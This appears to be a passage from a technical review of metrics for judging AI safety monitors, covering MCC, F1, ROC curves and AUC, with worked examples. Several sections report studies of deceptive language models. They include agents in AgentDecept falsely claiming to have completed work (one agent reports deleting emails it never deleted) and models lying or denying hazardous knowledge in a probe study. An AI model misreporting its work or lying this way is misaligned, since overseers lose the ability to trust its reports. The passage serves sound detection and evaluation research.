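Chicco and Jurman justify this convention with a limit. Suppose the monitor that never flags instead had a tiny number e of true positives and e false positives. As e shrinks, the numerator falls in proportion to e but the denominator only in proportion to √e, so the ratio goes to zero. The convention also makes practical sense, because it gives a monitor that never flags the same score as random flagging.

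Counting an undefined MCC as 0 matters when developers average MCC over several categories of harm. If the monitor never flags anything in one category, its MCC there is undefined, and leaving that value out would raise the average because the monitor failed in that category.

If every case in a test set belongs to one class, Chicco and Jurman set MCC to 1 when every verdict is right and to −1 when every verdict is wrong. By these rules, a monitor that raises no alarm on 10,000 harmless transcripts scores 1, but a monitor that raises a single alarm scores 0. The false positive rate is a much better measure for a set like that.

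### The matrices that made the case against F1

The best-known evidence in the 2020 paper is six confusion matrices that Chicco and Jurman invented, each with 100 cases, in which the positives are sick patients and the negatives are healthy ones. The table adds the F1 that a classifier would get on the same cases by flagging everyone.

| Case | TP | FN | FP | TN | Accuracy | F1 | F1 for flagging everyone | MCC |
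|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 90 | 1 | 9 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.95 | −0.03 |
| A2 | 5 | 70 | 6 | 19 | 0.24 | 0.12 | 0.86 | −0.24 |
| B1 | 47 | 3 | 45 | 5 | 0.52 | 0.66 | 0.67 | +0.07 |
| B2 | 10 | 40 | 4 | 46 | 0.56 | 0.31 | 0.67 | +0.17 |
| C1 | 9 | 1 | 89 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.17 | 0.18 | −0.19 |
| C2 | 2 | 9 | 1 | 88 | 0.90 | 0.29 | 0.20 | +0.31 |

In A1 the classifier flagged 99 of 100 patients, and the only one it didn't flag was sick. Accuracy and F1 are both at least 0.90, but MCC is slightly negative. In B1 the classifier flagged 92 of 100 patients, and F1 is 0.66 while MCC is 0.07. In C2 accuracy is the misleading score, because the classifier found only 2 of 11 sick patients.

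These examples show that F1 can look good for a useless classifier, but it does so only in A1 and B1, where at least half of the cases are positive. In both, F1 is slightly below the score for flagging every case, so comparing it with that baseline would have revealed the problem. In C1 and C2, where about a tenth of the cases are positive, F1 is already low. The argument is therefore stronger for balanced safety benchmarks than for deployed monitors, where harm is rare.

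Later writers don't always distinguish the two situations. *Artificial intelligence for antimicrobial resistance*, a review of models that predict which bacteria resist a drug, calls MCC the most robust metric for imbalanced data in that field. It discusses imbalance because resistant strains are rare, but its numerical example is A1, in which 91% of the cases are positive.

Chicco and Jurman also compared five classifiers on gene-expression data from 62 people, 40 of them with colon cancer. Gradient boosting had the highest MCC, 0.55, with a recall of 0.85 and a specificity of 0.69. A nearest-neighbour method had the highest F1 and accuracy, with a recall of 0.92 and a specificity of 0.52. They prefer the MCC ranking because it reflects the nearest-neighbour method's poor performance on healthy people. That is reasonable, but a doctor worried mainly about missed cancers could reasonably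 choose the nearest-neighbour method. The evidence is also thin, because each test set held about a dozen people and the results are averages over ten repetitions, with no report of how much they varied.

### The exchange in *PLOS Computational Biology*

The dispute has continued into 2026 over *Using genomic data and machine learning to predict antibiotic resistance*, a student tutorial that Faye Orcales and colleagues published in *PLOS Computational Biology* in December 2024. The tutorial taught accuracy, recall, precision and F1. Chicco and Jurman (2025) argued in the same journal, in *Comment on “Using genomic data and machine learning to predict antibiotic resistance”*, that accuracy and F1 mislead on unbalanced data and that students should use MCC.

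Their first example has nine positives, one negative and a classifier that flags everything. Accuracy is 0.900, F1 is 0.947 and MCC is undefined, which they regard as a useful warning. The second has 90 true positives, 4 misses, 5 false positives and 1 true negative. Accuracy is 0.91, F1 is 0.952 and MCC is 0.135. The third has five bacterial samples, with 3 true positives, 1 miss, 1 false positive and no true negatives. Accuracy is 0.60, F1 is 0.75 and MCC is −0.25.

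The tutorial's writers, Moctezuma Tan, Orcales and Pennings, replied in September 2026 with *Response to comment on “Using genomic data and machine learning”*. They reject the idea of a single best metric and want students to start with what a model is for. They ask students to imagine being doctors, for whom recall for resistance matters most if resistant strains are rare but missing one can be deadly. They agree that accuracy is usually the wrong metric to report in a research paper, but defend it as a first step in teaching.

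They also argue that Chicco and Jurman should have compared MCC with macro-F1, which, like MCC, covers both classes. In the five-sample example, F1 is 0.75 for the resistant class and 0 for the susceptible class, so macro-F1 is 0.375. This low score also reveals the failure, and the two F1 scores show which class caused it. Moctezuma Tan and colleagues add that non-technical users may find a scale from −1 to 1 hard to interpret.

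The reply is right that macro-F1 catches the same failure, but macro-F1 has no fixed value for a monitor with no skill. A monitor that never flags gets a macro-F1 of 0.497 in the running example, and the helpline model that flagged nobody got 0.412. By convention, both have an MCC of 0. However, unlike MCC, the separate F1 scores can show whether the monitor failed by flagging nobody or by flagging everybody.

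The two sides disagree less than the tone of the comment suggests. Chicco and Jurman recommend reporting recall, precision, specificity and negative predictive value alongside MCC, and say that MCC is "not a silver bullet". Someone with all four rates can apply the doctor's test without relying on any summary score. The two sides still disagree about which number to report when there is room for only one.

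### A fixed rule for weighing errors

For a safety monitor, the doctor's argument is the most serious objection to MCC. F-beta lets an operator choose how to weigh misses against false alarms, but MCC has no such setting. The cautious monitor from the previous section has the same F1 as the running example and nearly the same MCC. A third monitor, which flags 100 transcripts, 48 of them correctly, also has an MCC of about 0.47.

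| Monitor | TP | FN | FP | Precision | Recall | F1 | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running example | 80 | 20 | 198 | 0.288 | 0.800 | 0.423 | 0.472 |
| Cautious monitor | 29 | 71 | 8 | 0.784 | 0.290 | 0.423 | 0.474 |
| 100-flag monitor | 48 | 52 | 52 | 0.480 | 0.480 | 0.480 | 0.475 |

One of these monitors misses 20 harmful transcripts and another misses 71, but their MCCs are within 0.002 of each other. Including the true negatives doesn't help distinguish the monitors here, because all three pass nearly all of the harmless transcripts.

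The weight that the Matthews correlation coefficient gives a miss relative to a false alarm varies between monitors, even though the formula is fixed. One extra catch offsets about six extra false alarms for the running example, but only about one and a half for the cautious monitor. These ratios follow from the square root in the formula and the number of transcripts each monitor flags, rather than from anyone's deliberate choice.

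The Matthews correlation coefficient treats the two classes alike, which is a fair default for a general benchmark that has to rank monitors before anyone knows where operators will use them. But an operator who knows that a miss is far worse than a false alarm has no reason to accept that default.

### What does 0.472 mean?

An MCC of 0.472 has a less concrete meaning than precision, which is the share of flags that are correct. The square of the MCC, 0.223, is the share of the variance in the labels that the flags account for. That interpretation is statistically valid but not very useful for planning a review team.

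When a monitor flags exactly as many transcripts as are harmful, precision and recall are equal, and MCC simplifies to (recall − prevalence)/(1 − prevalence). This is the monitor's improvement in recall over random flagging, as a fraction of the largest improvement possible. By this measure, an MCC of 0.472 is as good as flagging 100 transcripts when 100 are harmful, with 48 of the flags correct.

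The reading is only an equivalence, since the running monitor flags 278 transcripts. With that many flags, its MCC could not exceed 0.594, because even if it caught all 100 harmful transcripts, the other 178 flags would be false alarms. Some of the gap between 0.472 and 1 therefore comes from how often the monitor flags, but we can't tell how much from the score alone.

Some researchers rescale MCC to (MCC + 1)/2 so that it runs from 0 to 1, which makes it easier to plot beside other metrics. The running example then scores 0.736 and random flagging scores 0.5. A reader used to F1 may mistake a score of 0.5 for a mediocre result when it is no better than chance.

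### Choosing the threshold on the test data

MCC is calculated from yes-or-no verdicts, so it depends on the threshold. If developers try every threshold on the test set and report the highest MCC, that figure will be too high, because some thresholds do well on that set by luck.

Choosing the threshold after seeing the test results can inflate MCC, and F1 has the same problem. Suppose a monitor gives random scores to ten transcripts, one of which is harmful. If the threshold flags a fixed number of transcripts, the average MCC is 0. But an evaluator who sees the results first can place the threshold just below the harmful transcript's score. MCC is then 1 if that transcript ranks first, 0.67 if it ranks second, and 0.33 if it ranks fifth. Averaged over all ten possible ranks, the best MCC is about 0.37, even though the scores are random. The effect shrinks as the number of harmful cases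 grows, but many safety test sets contain few harmful cases in each category.

Choosing the threshold on separate validation data and then keeping it fixed solves this problem. *SoftMCC* (Canay, 2026) sets each model's threshold on validation data, then computes MCC on a test set. Evaluators could also report the best MCC on the test set next to the one at the chosen threshold, as long as they label the two clearly. A large gap would suggest that the threshold transferred badly or that the best value was partly luck.

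### The MCC-F1 curve and SoftMCC

MCC is calculated at a single threshold. *The MCC-F1 curve* (Cao, Chicco and Hoffman, 2020) plots MCC, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, against F1 as the threshold varies. A perfect monitor reaches the point (1, 1), and random flagging lies on the horizontal line at 0.5. The curve normally starts near (0, 0.5), where the monitor flags almost nothing, and ends near the 0.5 line at the F1 for flagging everything. It leaves out the points for flagging nothing and flagging everything because MCC is undefined there. The best threshold is the one whose point is closest to (1, 1).

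Cao and colleagues also condense the curve into one number. They divide the curve at the best threshold and group the points on each side into narrow bands of MCC. They average the distance to (1, 1) within each band and then across the bands, and convert the result to a score from 0 to 1. Averaging within bands first keeps a long run of poor thresholds from dominating the score when the monitor does very well at others.

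The curve shows how quickly performance drops as the threshold moves away from the best one, which a single MCC can't show. It doesn't help much with weighing one kind of error against the other. The running example is at (0.423, 0.736) and the cautious monitor is at (0.423, 0.737), so the two points nearly coincide on this plot. If developers choose the best threshold using the test data, the score at that threshold is too optimistic for the reason above.

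When a monitor's scores are probabilities, Canay's SoftMCC removes the threshold by counting each transcript partly as a flag and partly as a pass. A harmful transcript with a score of 0.3 adds 0.3 to the true positives and 0.7 to the false negatives. SoftMCC then applies the usual MCC formula to these fractional counts. If every score is 0 or 1, SoftMCC equals MCC.

A drawback of SoftMCC is that it depends on how well calibrated the scores are. Suppose a monitor gave every harmful transcript in the running example a score of 0.3 and every harmless one 0.001. Any threshold between those scores would separate the two groups perfectly and give an MCC of 1, but SoftMCC would be only 0.47. For perfectly calibrated scores, Canay proves that SoftMCC equals the Brier skill score, an established measure of how much a set of probabilities improves on always predicting the base rate.

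Canay tested SoftMCC as a way to choose among models before deployment. The experiment covered 18 imbalanced classification tasks on tabular data, each with 12 random splits and five candidate models. SoftMCC ranked the candidates more consistently across splits than the alternatives did. The average agreement between its rankings, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.66, compared with 0.46 for MCC at its best validation threshold and 0.41 for MCC at a threshold of 0.5.

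But the models SoftMCC chose were no better. Their average MCC on test data was 0.558, compared with 0.563 for models chosen by MCC at its best validation threshold and 0.564 for those chosen by F1 at its best. Only the deficit against F1 remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons, and a test across the 18 tasks found no significant difference among the selection methods. Some tasks shared data, and when Canay grouped the related ones, SoftMCC's advantage in consistency was clear only against MCC at a threshold of 0.5. None of the tasks involved text, so it is still unclear whether SoftMCC would be useful for language-model monitors.

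### An early test on safety monitors

MCC was used to evaluate safety monitors before most current language-model monitors existed. *Benchmarking Safety Monitors for Image Classifiers with Machine Learning* (Ferreira, Guiochet and colleagues, 2021) tested three monitors that watch an image classifier and cancel its answer when an image looks unlike the training data. One monitor uses the image, one uses the classifier's internal activations, and one, ODIN, uses the classifier's confidence in its output. The 79 test datasets included unfamiliar kinds of object, noise, corrupted images, changes such as snow and fog, and adversarial attacks, which alter an image slightly to fool the classifier.

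Ferreira and colleagues concluded that the monitors were no more accurate overall than a random one, but individual results varied widely. The monitor that reads images had an MCC of 0.81 on traffic signs in heavy snow and −0.28 on traffic signs in heavy fog. The three monitors' MCC ranks across the datasets did not differ significantly.

MCC was most useful where a monitor flagged nearly everything. On photographs altered to look snowy, the monitor that reads activations had a recall of 1.0, but its false positive rate was also 1.0 and its MCC was 0. When ODIN faced an adversarial attack on everyday photographs, it caught only 19% of the altered images, and both its MCC (0.06) and its ordinary F1 (0.25) were low. That F1 is for the altered images alone and is worked out from the reported precision of 0.37 and recall of 0.19. Ferreira and colleagues report a micro-F1 of 0.62, which is higher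 because it also covers the unaltered images, which were the majority.

The benchmark also measured the combined system on familiar images. The traffic-sign classifier alone had an MCC of 0.96. Attaching any of the monitors lowered this to between 0.50 and 0.64, because false alarms cancelled correct answers. The classifier was a small network of about 100,000 parameters, so these figures are weak evidence about modern monitors, but false alarms would also cancel correct answers in any system that acts automatically on a flag.

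ODIN's results on traffic signs also show the limits of MCC at one threshold. Ferreira and colleagues set the threshold from the lowest confidence that ODIN gave on its training data, so the test data did not affect the choice. When they mixed familiar German signs with unfamiliar Belgian ones, ODIN flagged all of the Belgian signs and 99% of the German ones, for an MCC of 0.03. Its scores may have carried no information about which signs were unfamiliar, or the threshold may have been in the wrong place. Telling which requires ODIN's results at other thresholds.

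## The ROC curve: judging a monitor at every threshold

The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows recall and the false positive rate at every threshold, whereas ODIN's single result covers only one. The name comes from the operators of military radar receivers in the 1940s, who had to decide whether a blip was an enemy target, an allied ship or noise.

### Why separate the ranking from the threshold

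The previous section compared three monitors with nearly the same MCC. Their positions on a ROC plot are:

| Monitor | Flags | False positive rate | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious monitor | 37 | 0.0008 | 0.29 |
| 100-flag monitor | 100 | 0.0053 | 0.48 |
| Running example | 278 | 0.0200 | 0.80 |

All three rows could come from the same monitor at different thresholds, since both rates rise from each row to the next. If they did, no row would show a better detector than the others, because only the threshold would differ. Comparing whole ROC curves shows whether monitors differ in how well they detect or only in where their thresholds are set.

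Theory also gives a reason to judge the ranking first. *Ranking and empirical minimization of U-statistics* proves that ranking cases by their true probability of being positive gives the highest possible ROC curve at every point. The best possible ranking is therefore the same whichever threshold the operator chooses.

The other main argument for ROC analysis is that a change in prevalence alone does not affect the values on either axis, and prevalence differs greatly between monitored systems. *AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested how often AI agents misreport their own work under pressure. Among the cases it could decide, a judge model found deception in 24.8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 2.2% for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. A monitor with the running example's recall of 0.80 and false positive rate of 0.02 would have a precision of 0.93 on the first agent and 0.47 on the second. Its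 ROC point would be the same for both if the two agents' lies were equally easy to tell from their honest reports.

### Building a curve by hand

Suppose a monitor scores nine transcripts. The four harmful ones get 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.35, and the five harmless ones get 0.7, 0.5, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1. To draw the curve, start with a threshold above every score, where the monitor flags nothing, and lower it past one score at a time.

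| Threshold | Newly flagged case | TP | FP | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| above 0.9 | none | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9 | harmful | 1 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 0.8 | harmful | 2 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.7 | harmless | 2 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.2 |
| 0.6 | harmful | 3 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.2 |
| 0.5 | harmless | 3 | 2 | 0.75 | 0.4 |
| 0.4 | harmless | 3 | 3 | 0.75 | 0.6 |
| 0.35 | harmful | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0.6 |
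| 0.2 | harmless | 4 | 4 | 1 | 0.8 |
| 0.1 | harmless | 4 | 5 | 1 | 1 |

Each row is a point with the false positive rate on the horizontal axis and recall on the vertical axis. Flagging a harmful case moves the curve up by a quarter, and flagging a harmless case moves it right by a fifth. The curve is a staircase from the bottom left corner, where the monitor flags nothing, to the top right, where it flags everything. A perfect monitor's curve would rise to the top left corner before moving right.

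The staircase shows how many false alarms come with catching each additional harmful transcript. The monitor catches the first two with no false alarms and the third with one, but catching the last means accepting three false alarms out of a possible five. Thresholds of 0.5 and 0.4 are pointless because they add false alarms without catching any more harmful transcripts than 0.6 does.

Some authors plot specificity instead of the false positive rate on the horizontal axis. The tutorial *Data, Numbers, and Geometry* (2026) does this, so its curve is a mirror image of the usual one.

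### What the area counts

The area under the curve (AUC) condenses the whole staircase into one number. Each harmless case contributes a column a fifth wide, and the height of the column is the share of harmful cases that scored above that harmless case. Two of the four harmful cases scored above 0.7, three above 0.5, three above 0.4, and all four above 0.2 and 0.1. So

AUC = (1/5) × (2/4 + 3/4 + 3/4 + 4/4 + 4/4) = 16/20 = 0.80

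There are 20 ways to pair a harmful case with a harmless one, and the harmful case has the higher score in 16 of them. AUC is therefore the probability that a random harmful case scores above a random harmless one. The harmful cases at 0.9 and 0.8 each score above all five harmless cases, the one at 0.6 scores above four and the one at 0.35 above two, which adds up to 16.

A pair with tied scores counts as half, which *Reasoning About Generalization via Conditional Mutual Information* (2020) explains as breaking ties at random. If the third harmful transcript had scored 0.7 instead of 0.6, it would have tied with the top harmless one, and the AUC would have been 16.5/20, or 0.825. AUC is undefined if every case in a test set belongs to the same class, because there are no pairs to count.

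The pair count also shows why prevalence does not affect AUC. Doubling every harmless case in the example would give 32 wins in 40 pairs, which is still 0.80. *On the Geometry of Receiver Operating Characteristic and Precision-Recall Curves* (2025) expresses the same fact in continuous form, where the distribution of scores within each class fully determines AUC.

AUC depends only on the order of the scores, not their exact values, as *Exploiting an Oracle that Reports AUC Scores in Machine Learning Contests* (2015) points out. The monitor in the previous section that gave every harmful transcript 0.3 and every harmless one 0.001 has an AUC of 1, although it would flag nothing at a threshold of 0.5. Ignoring the exact values is a strength if the operator will choose a threshold from data anyway, but a weakness if the operator wants to read the scores as probabilities, because AUC does not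 measure calibration.

*Beyond Liars' Bench* (Moustafa, Feser and Mai, 2026) shows how much a default threshold can distort a comparison. It tests several kinds of activation probe trained to detect a language model's lies. In one test set, the model chose answers that it believed to be false when questions came in a harmful context. Three of the probes, reading the same early layer, had AUCs of 0.64, 0.64 and 0.62, but at the default threshold of 0.5 their recalls were 0.96, 0.39 and 0.00. Someone who looked only at recall would choose the first probe and reject the third, even though all three were similarly weak at ranking the cases.

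### On, above and below the diagonal

A monitor that flags 30% of cases at random has a recall and a false positive rate of 0.3. The two are equal whatever share of cases it flags, so the ROC curve for random flagging is the diagonal from the bottom left corner to the top right, and the area under it is 0.5.

The height of a point above the diagonal is recall minus the false positive rate, also called informedness. It is 0.78 for the running example and only 0.01 for ODIN on the traffic signs. The low value doesn't prove that ODIN's scores were useless, because ODIN's point is close to the top right corner, where every ROC curve ends, and a point there is compatible with almost any curve.

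A curve below the diagonal means that the monitor tends to rank cases backwards. Moustafa and colleagues found this on a test set in which a model falsely denies knowing how to do something hazardous. Most of their probes had AUCs between 0.12 and 0.16. Reversing every score would turn an AUC of 0.13 into 0.87 on this set, but it would make their logistic probe worse on another set, where the model argued for a false claim about itself, such as being human. The probe's AUC there was 0.84, and reversing the scores would lower it to 0.16. An operator who doesn't know which kind of lie to expect therefore can't tell whether to reverse the scores.

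### Curves that cross

If one monitor's curve is above another's everywhere, it has the higher recall at every false positive rate and a higher AUC. Real curves often cross, and then AUC isn't enough to choose between the monitors.

Suppose a second monitor scores the same nine transcripts. It gives its highest score to a harmless transcript, its next four to the four harmful ones, and its lowest four to the other harmless ones. It misorders the four pairs that include the top-scoring harmless transcript and orders the other 16 correctly, so its AUC is also 0.80. An operator who can't accept any false alarms should choose the first monitor, which catches two harmful transcripts before its first false alarm, while the second catches none. An operator who can accept one false alarm should choose the second monitor, because it then catches all four harmful transcripts and the first catches three.

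*Data, Numbers, and Geometry* gives the same warning about classifiers with equal AUCs when the task requires very high specificity. It recommends comparing the curves directly but notes that this becomes cumbersome with many models, which is why AUC remains the standard proxy.

### Monitors that answer in words

A ROC curve needs a score for every case, but many guard models only output a word. The usual solution is to compute a score from the probability of the first output token, which for Llama Guard is "safe" or "unsafe". *TWGuard* uses such scores to draw a precision-recall curve, and the same scores would give a ROC curve.

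This works only if the verdict comes first. If a judge model reasons before it answers, an evaluator has to read the probability at the verdict rather than at the first token. Another option is to ask the judge for a rating from 0 to 10, but the ratings will have many ties and the curve will be coarse, with at most ten points between the two corners.

A monitor that answers only yes or no gives a single point on the ROC curve. Qwen3Guard, a guard model with three answers (safe, controversial and unsafe), gives two points, because an operator can treat "controversial" as either a flag or a pass. In *TWGuard*'s tests on prompts from Taiwan, treating it as a flag roughly tripled the false positive rate.

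Software will often return an AUC even for a monitor that outputs only yes or no, by drawing straight lines from its single point to the corners (0, 0) and (1, 1). For the running example this gives 0.89, the average of recall (0.80) and specificity (0.98). The true AUC could be anywhere from 0.784 to 0.996, depending on how the monitor would perform at untested thresholds. An AUC reported for a monitor without scores therefore summarizes only one threshold.

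One point from each monitor can be enough to compare them. On the Taiwanese prompts, fine-tuning raised Llama Guard's recall from 0.564 to 0.940 and lowered its false positive rate from 0.026 to 0.002. Moving a threshold can't raise recall while lowering the false positive rate, so the fine-tuning must have improved how the model ranks the cases.

### A high AUC with weak detection

*AgentDecept* shows how little a high AUC can guarantee. Its agents carry out everyday tasks in simulated applications such as email, shopping and payments, and something in the task pressures them to misreport. In one case, Gemini 3.1 Pro used up its query quota, deleted nothing, and reported that it had deleted every eligible email thread. A judge model compared each agent's reports with the record of its actions and labelled explicit false claims as falsification.

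Zhang and colleagues then replayed the transcripts through GLM-4.7-Flash, an open-weight model, and trained probes on its activations. A probe's score for a trajectory is its highest score on any token the agent wrote. They tested the falsification probe alone and a combined detector that fires when any of three probes, for falsification, concealment and evasive wording, crosses its threshold. The table gives the results on real trajectories from Gemini models, with counts calculated from the reported percentages.

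| Detector | Positives | AUC | Caught at 1% false positives | Caught at 2% | Caught at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falsification probe | 37 | 0.979 | 7 (18.9%) | 21 (56.8%) | 37 (100%) |
| Combined detector | 39 | 0.943 | 7 (17.9%) | 14 (35.9%) | 29 (74.4%) |

The falsification probe missed four positives in five at the strictest limit on false alarms and more than two in five at the next, even though most readers would take its AUC of 0.979 to mean the problem was nearly solved. Zhang and colleagues also warn that a high AUC does not ensure high sensitivity when the limit on false alarms is strict.

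The reason is geometric. The part of the plot with false positive rates up to 0.02 is a strip only 0.02 wide, so it contributes at most 0.02 to the area, however well or badly the monitor does there. More precisely, suppose the curve has recall r at a false positive rate of f. To the left of f it can't be higher than r, and to the right it can't be higher than 1, so AUC is at most f × r + (1 − f). Rearranging gives

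False positive rate × miss rate ≤ 1 − AUC

This inequality must hold at every threshold. Chicco and Jurman derive an equivalent limit in terms of recall and specificity. With an AUC of 0.979, the right side is 0.021. At a false positive rate of 0.02, the left side can't exceed 0.02 even if the monitor misses everything, so this AUC doesn't guarantee that the monitor detects anything at that rate. To guarantee the running example's recall of 0.80 at the same rate, a monitor would need an AUC above 0.996.

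The table reports recall per trajectory, but Zhang and colleagues calibrated the false positive rate per neutral turn, and trajectories in the benchmark average 16 turns. An operator who reviews whole trajectories would therefore probably see false alarms on more than 2% of the honest ones. If the AUC compares whole trajectories, which seems likely from the reported numbers of positives and negatives, the inequality puts that share at no more than about 5% (0.021/0.432 ≈ 0.049). The recall estimates are also imprecise because they come from only 37 positives.

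To see how such a pattern can arise, suppose a monitor easily dismisses 95% of harmless cases but can't tell the other 5% from harmful ones at all. It scores the harmful case higher in every pair with an easy harmless case and in half the pairs with a hard one, so its AUC is 0.95 + 0.025 = 0.975. Its recall is 20% at a false positive rate of 1%, 40% at 2% and 100% at 5%, which is not far from the falsification probe's results. A monitor can therefore have an AUC near 0.98 and still have no skill on the cases that matter most, though this doesn't show that the probe works this way.

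*An interpretable alternative to the F1 measure* (2023) considers data of this kind, in which the positives overlap with a "difficult" group of negatives, and stresses that AUC describes only a randomly chosen pair. Evaluators can therefore raise AUC by adding easy harmless cases. Five more harmless transcripts with scores of 0.05 would bring the hand-built example to 36 wins in 40 pairs, an AUC of 0.90, although the monitor would be no better at separating the original nine transcripts. AUC is independent of prevalence only when the new harmless cases are like the old ones.

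### Recall at a fixed false positive rate

The most direct remedy is to report recall at the false positive rate the operator can accept. An evaluator runs the monitor on harmless cases, finds the threshold that flags the permitted share of them, and measures recall on harmful cases at that threshold. This recall is the height of the ROC curve at the accepted false positive rate.

The limit on the false positive rate should depend on the operator's situation. In the running example, 9,900 of the 10,000 transcripts are harmless, so if reviewers had time for about 100 false alarms, the limit would be about 1%. At a limit of 5%, they would face 495 false alarms. Papers that report recall at several limits, as *AgentDecept* does, let operators with different capacities find the recall at the limit that suits them.

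Strict limits on the false alarm rate require many harmless test cases. A 1% limit allows 100 false alarms among 10,000 harmless cases but only one among 100, so with 100 cases the threshold depends on the highest or second-highest score. The threshold should also come from separate data, for the same reason as with MCC. Even then, updates to the underlying model can shift the false alarm rate, as *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* found, so an operator has to keep checking it.

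This measure can also reveal a loss that looks mild in the AUC, as with the combined detector in *AgentDecept*. At the 5% limit, the falsification probe caught all 37 of its positives, while the combined detector caught 29 of 39, so adding two probes apparently caused at least eight cases of falsification to be missed. The AUC fell only from 0.979 to 0.943. The cases were probably missed because the three probes had to share the same allowance of false alarms, so each needed a stricter threshold.

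Partial AUC covers a range of thresholds, rather than one or all of them. It is the area under part of the curve, usually from a false positive rate of 0 up to some limit, and dividing it by the limit gives the average recall over that range. In terms of pairs, it compares the harmful cases with only the highest-scoring harmless ones. For the hand-built example and a limit of 0.2, only the harmless transcript with a score of 0.7 counts. Two of the four harmful transcripts score higher, so the partial AUC divided by the limit is 0.5. Developers can also train a monitor to maximize partial AUC directly, as *Partial AUC Maximization via Nonlinear Scoring Functions* (2018) describes.

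The two remedies can rank monitors differently. With one false alarm allowed, the second monitor from the crossing example has a recall of 1, against 0.75 for the first. But its partial AUC up to 0.2 is 0, against 0.5 for the first, because it catches nothing before its first false alarm. Recall at a fixed rate is better when the operator knows the limit, while partial AUC suits a benchmark whose users have different but strict limits. Random flagging has a partial AUC of half the limit instead of 0.5, so with a limit of 0.02, a partial AUC of 0.3 is 30 times what chance would give.

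### Should MCC replace AUC?

Chicco and Jurman (2023) go further and argue for retiring AUC, because a point on the ROC plot leaves too much undetermined and an area leaves even more. In their example, recall is 0.6 and the false positive rate is 0.1. If we scale the example to 30 cases, these rates fit a confusion matrix with 12 true positives, 8 misses, 1 false positive and 9 true negatives, which has an MCC of 0.48. They also fit one with 6 true positives, 4 misses, 2 false positives and 18 true negatives, which has an MCC of 0.53.

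The differences can be much larger. Writing k for the ratio of harmful to harmless cases, their formula for MCC becomes

MCC = (recall − false positive rate)/√[(false positive rate + k × recall)(miss rate + specificity/k)]

The running example's recall of 0.80 and false positive rate of 0.02 then fit all of these matrices:

| Prevalence | TP | FN | FP | TN | Precision | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
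| 0.50 | 4,000 | 1,000 | 100 | 4,900 | 0.976 | 0.793 |
| 0.10 | 800 | 200 | 180 | 8,820 | 0.816 | 0.787 |
| 0.01 | 80 | 20 | 198 | 9,702 | 0.288 | 0.472 |

The MCC at this one point can be anywhere from just above 0 to 0.82, depending on prevalence. Chicco and Jurman conclude that very different situations look the same on the ROC plot. They add that partial AUC doesn't help, because it also carries no information about precision or negative predictive value.

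They are right that AUC can't show whether a monitor's flags are worth reading. But the formula also shows that a ROC point lacks only the prevalence. All monitors tested on the same cases face the same prevalence, so within one test each point corresponds to exactly one confusion matrix. Across tests, a reader who knows the prevalence can calculate the matrix's proportions from the point. The objection therefore applies much more to publishing a ROC curve without the prevalence than to the curve itself.

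Chicco and Jurman also simulated about 70,000 classification tasks with prevalences between 0.05 and 0.5. AUC and MCC rose together overall, but among tasks with an AUC near 1, MCC ranged from about 0.2 to 1. They attribute the low values to unbalanced data in which the classifier keeps getting a few cases of the rarer class wrong. The threshold could also be a cause, because they computed MCC at 0.5 throughout. At that threshold, the monitor with scores of 0.3 and 0.001 would have an AUC of 1 but, by the usual convention, an MCC of 0, solely because the threshold is too high.

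The same doubt applies to their three medical examples, in which they trained a standard classifier on patient records.

| Patients | AUC | MCC at a threshold of 0.5 | Main weakness at that threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hepatitis C | 0.781 | 0.135 | precision close to zero |
| Chronic kidney disease | 0.875 | 0.128 | low specificity |
| Liver cancer | 0.657 | 0.144 | very low negative predictive value |

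The hepatitis case supports their argument, because the AUC looks respectable but almost none of the positive predictions are correct. In the kidney case, the high AUC and low specificity may just mean that the ranking was decent and 0.5 was a bad threshold. They also describe an AUC of 0.657 as good performance, but many people used to the scale would disagree.

They also repeat a complaint from Lobo and colleagues that AUC includes the square of the plot where recall and specificity are both below 0.5. This square has an area of 0.25 and makes up 30% of the AUC of 0.834 in their illustration. It makes the AUC look more impressive, but it lies entirely under every curve that stays above the diagonal, so it adds the same 0.25 to the AUC of every such monitor and can't change which one has the higher AUC.

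### Consistency across prevalence

Li (2024), in *Area under the ROC Curve has the Most Consistent Evaluation*, treats independence from prevalence as a virtue and reaches the opposite conclusion from Chicco and Jurman. Li used records of 6,214 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, 45% of whom reoffended. Li repeatedly swapped 30 cases of one class for 30 of the other to create 156 versions of the data, all the same size, with prevalence from about 0.08 to 0.83. For each version, Li ranked five machine learning models and a random guesser by 18 metrics and the basic counts, then measured how much each model's rank varied across the versions.

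AUC gave the steadiest rankings as the class sizes changed. For the five trained models, the variance in rank was between 0.11 and 0.42 under AUC, between 0.59 and 1.25 under MCC, and between 1.26 and 2.21 under F1. If model quality stays roughly constant while the class sizes change, an evaluator would want the ranking to stay constant too.

Some of AUC's advantage in this comparison comes from Li's use of a 0.5 threshold for every other metric. At the lowest prevalence, the models' recall fell almost to zero, presumably because models trained on few positives seldom give anyone a probability above 0.5. A sensible developer would lower the threshold in that case. In Li's follow-up, averaging the most variable metrics over more thresholds made them steadier, which supports the view that the fixed threshold put them at a disadvantage.

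Consistency alone also doesn't make a metric good. Li writes that MCC was the second steadiest metric for most models, but in the paper's table accuracy had a lower variance than MCC for four of the five trained models. Accuracy is higher for a monitor that never flags than for the monitor in the running example, so few people would choose it for a safety monitor, however stable its rankings are.

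Li's results do establish that MCC is a poor way to compare performance across test sets with different prevalences. The example monitor would have an MCC of 0.79 on a balanced benchmark and 0.47 on traffic with 1% harm, even though its true and false positive rates are the same on both. Chicco and Jurman's recommendation is narrower than their title suggests. They consider MCC the most informative measure when both classes matter equally, and say that other rates may be more useful when one class matters more.

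### What a representation encodes

AUC is most suitable when nobody is about to deploy a monitor. Moustafa and colleagues studied how well a language model's activations separate truthful answers from lies, and whether this depends on the layer and the kind of lie. They chose AUC as their main measure because it doesn't depend on a threshold. They acknowledge that a deployed lie detector would need strict limits on false positives, since it could otherwise penalise honest behaviour, but leave those limits to future work.

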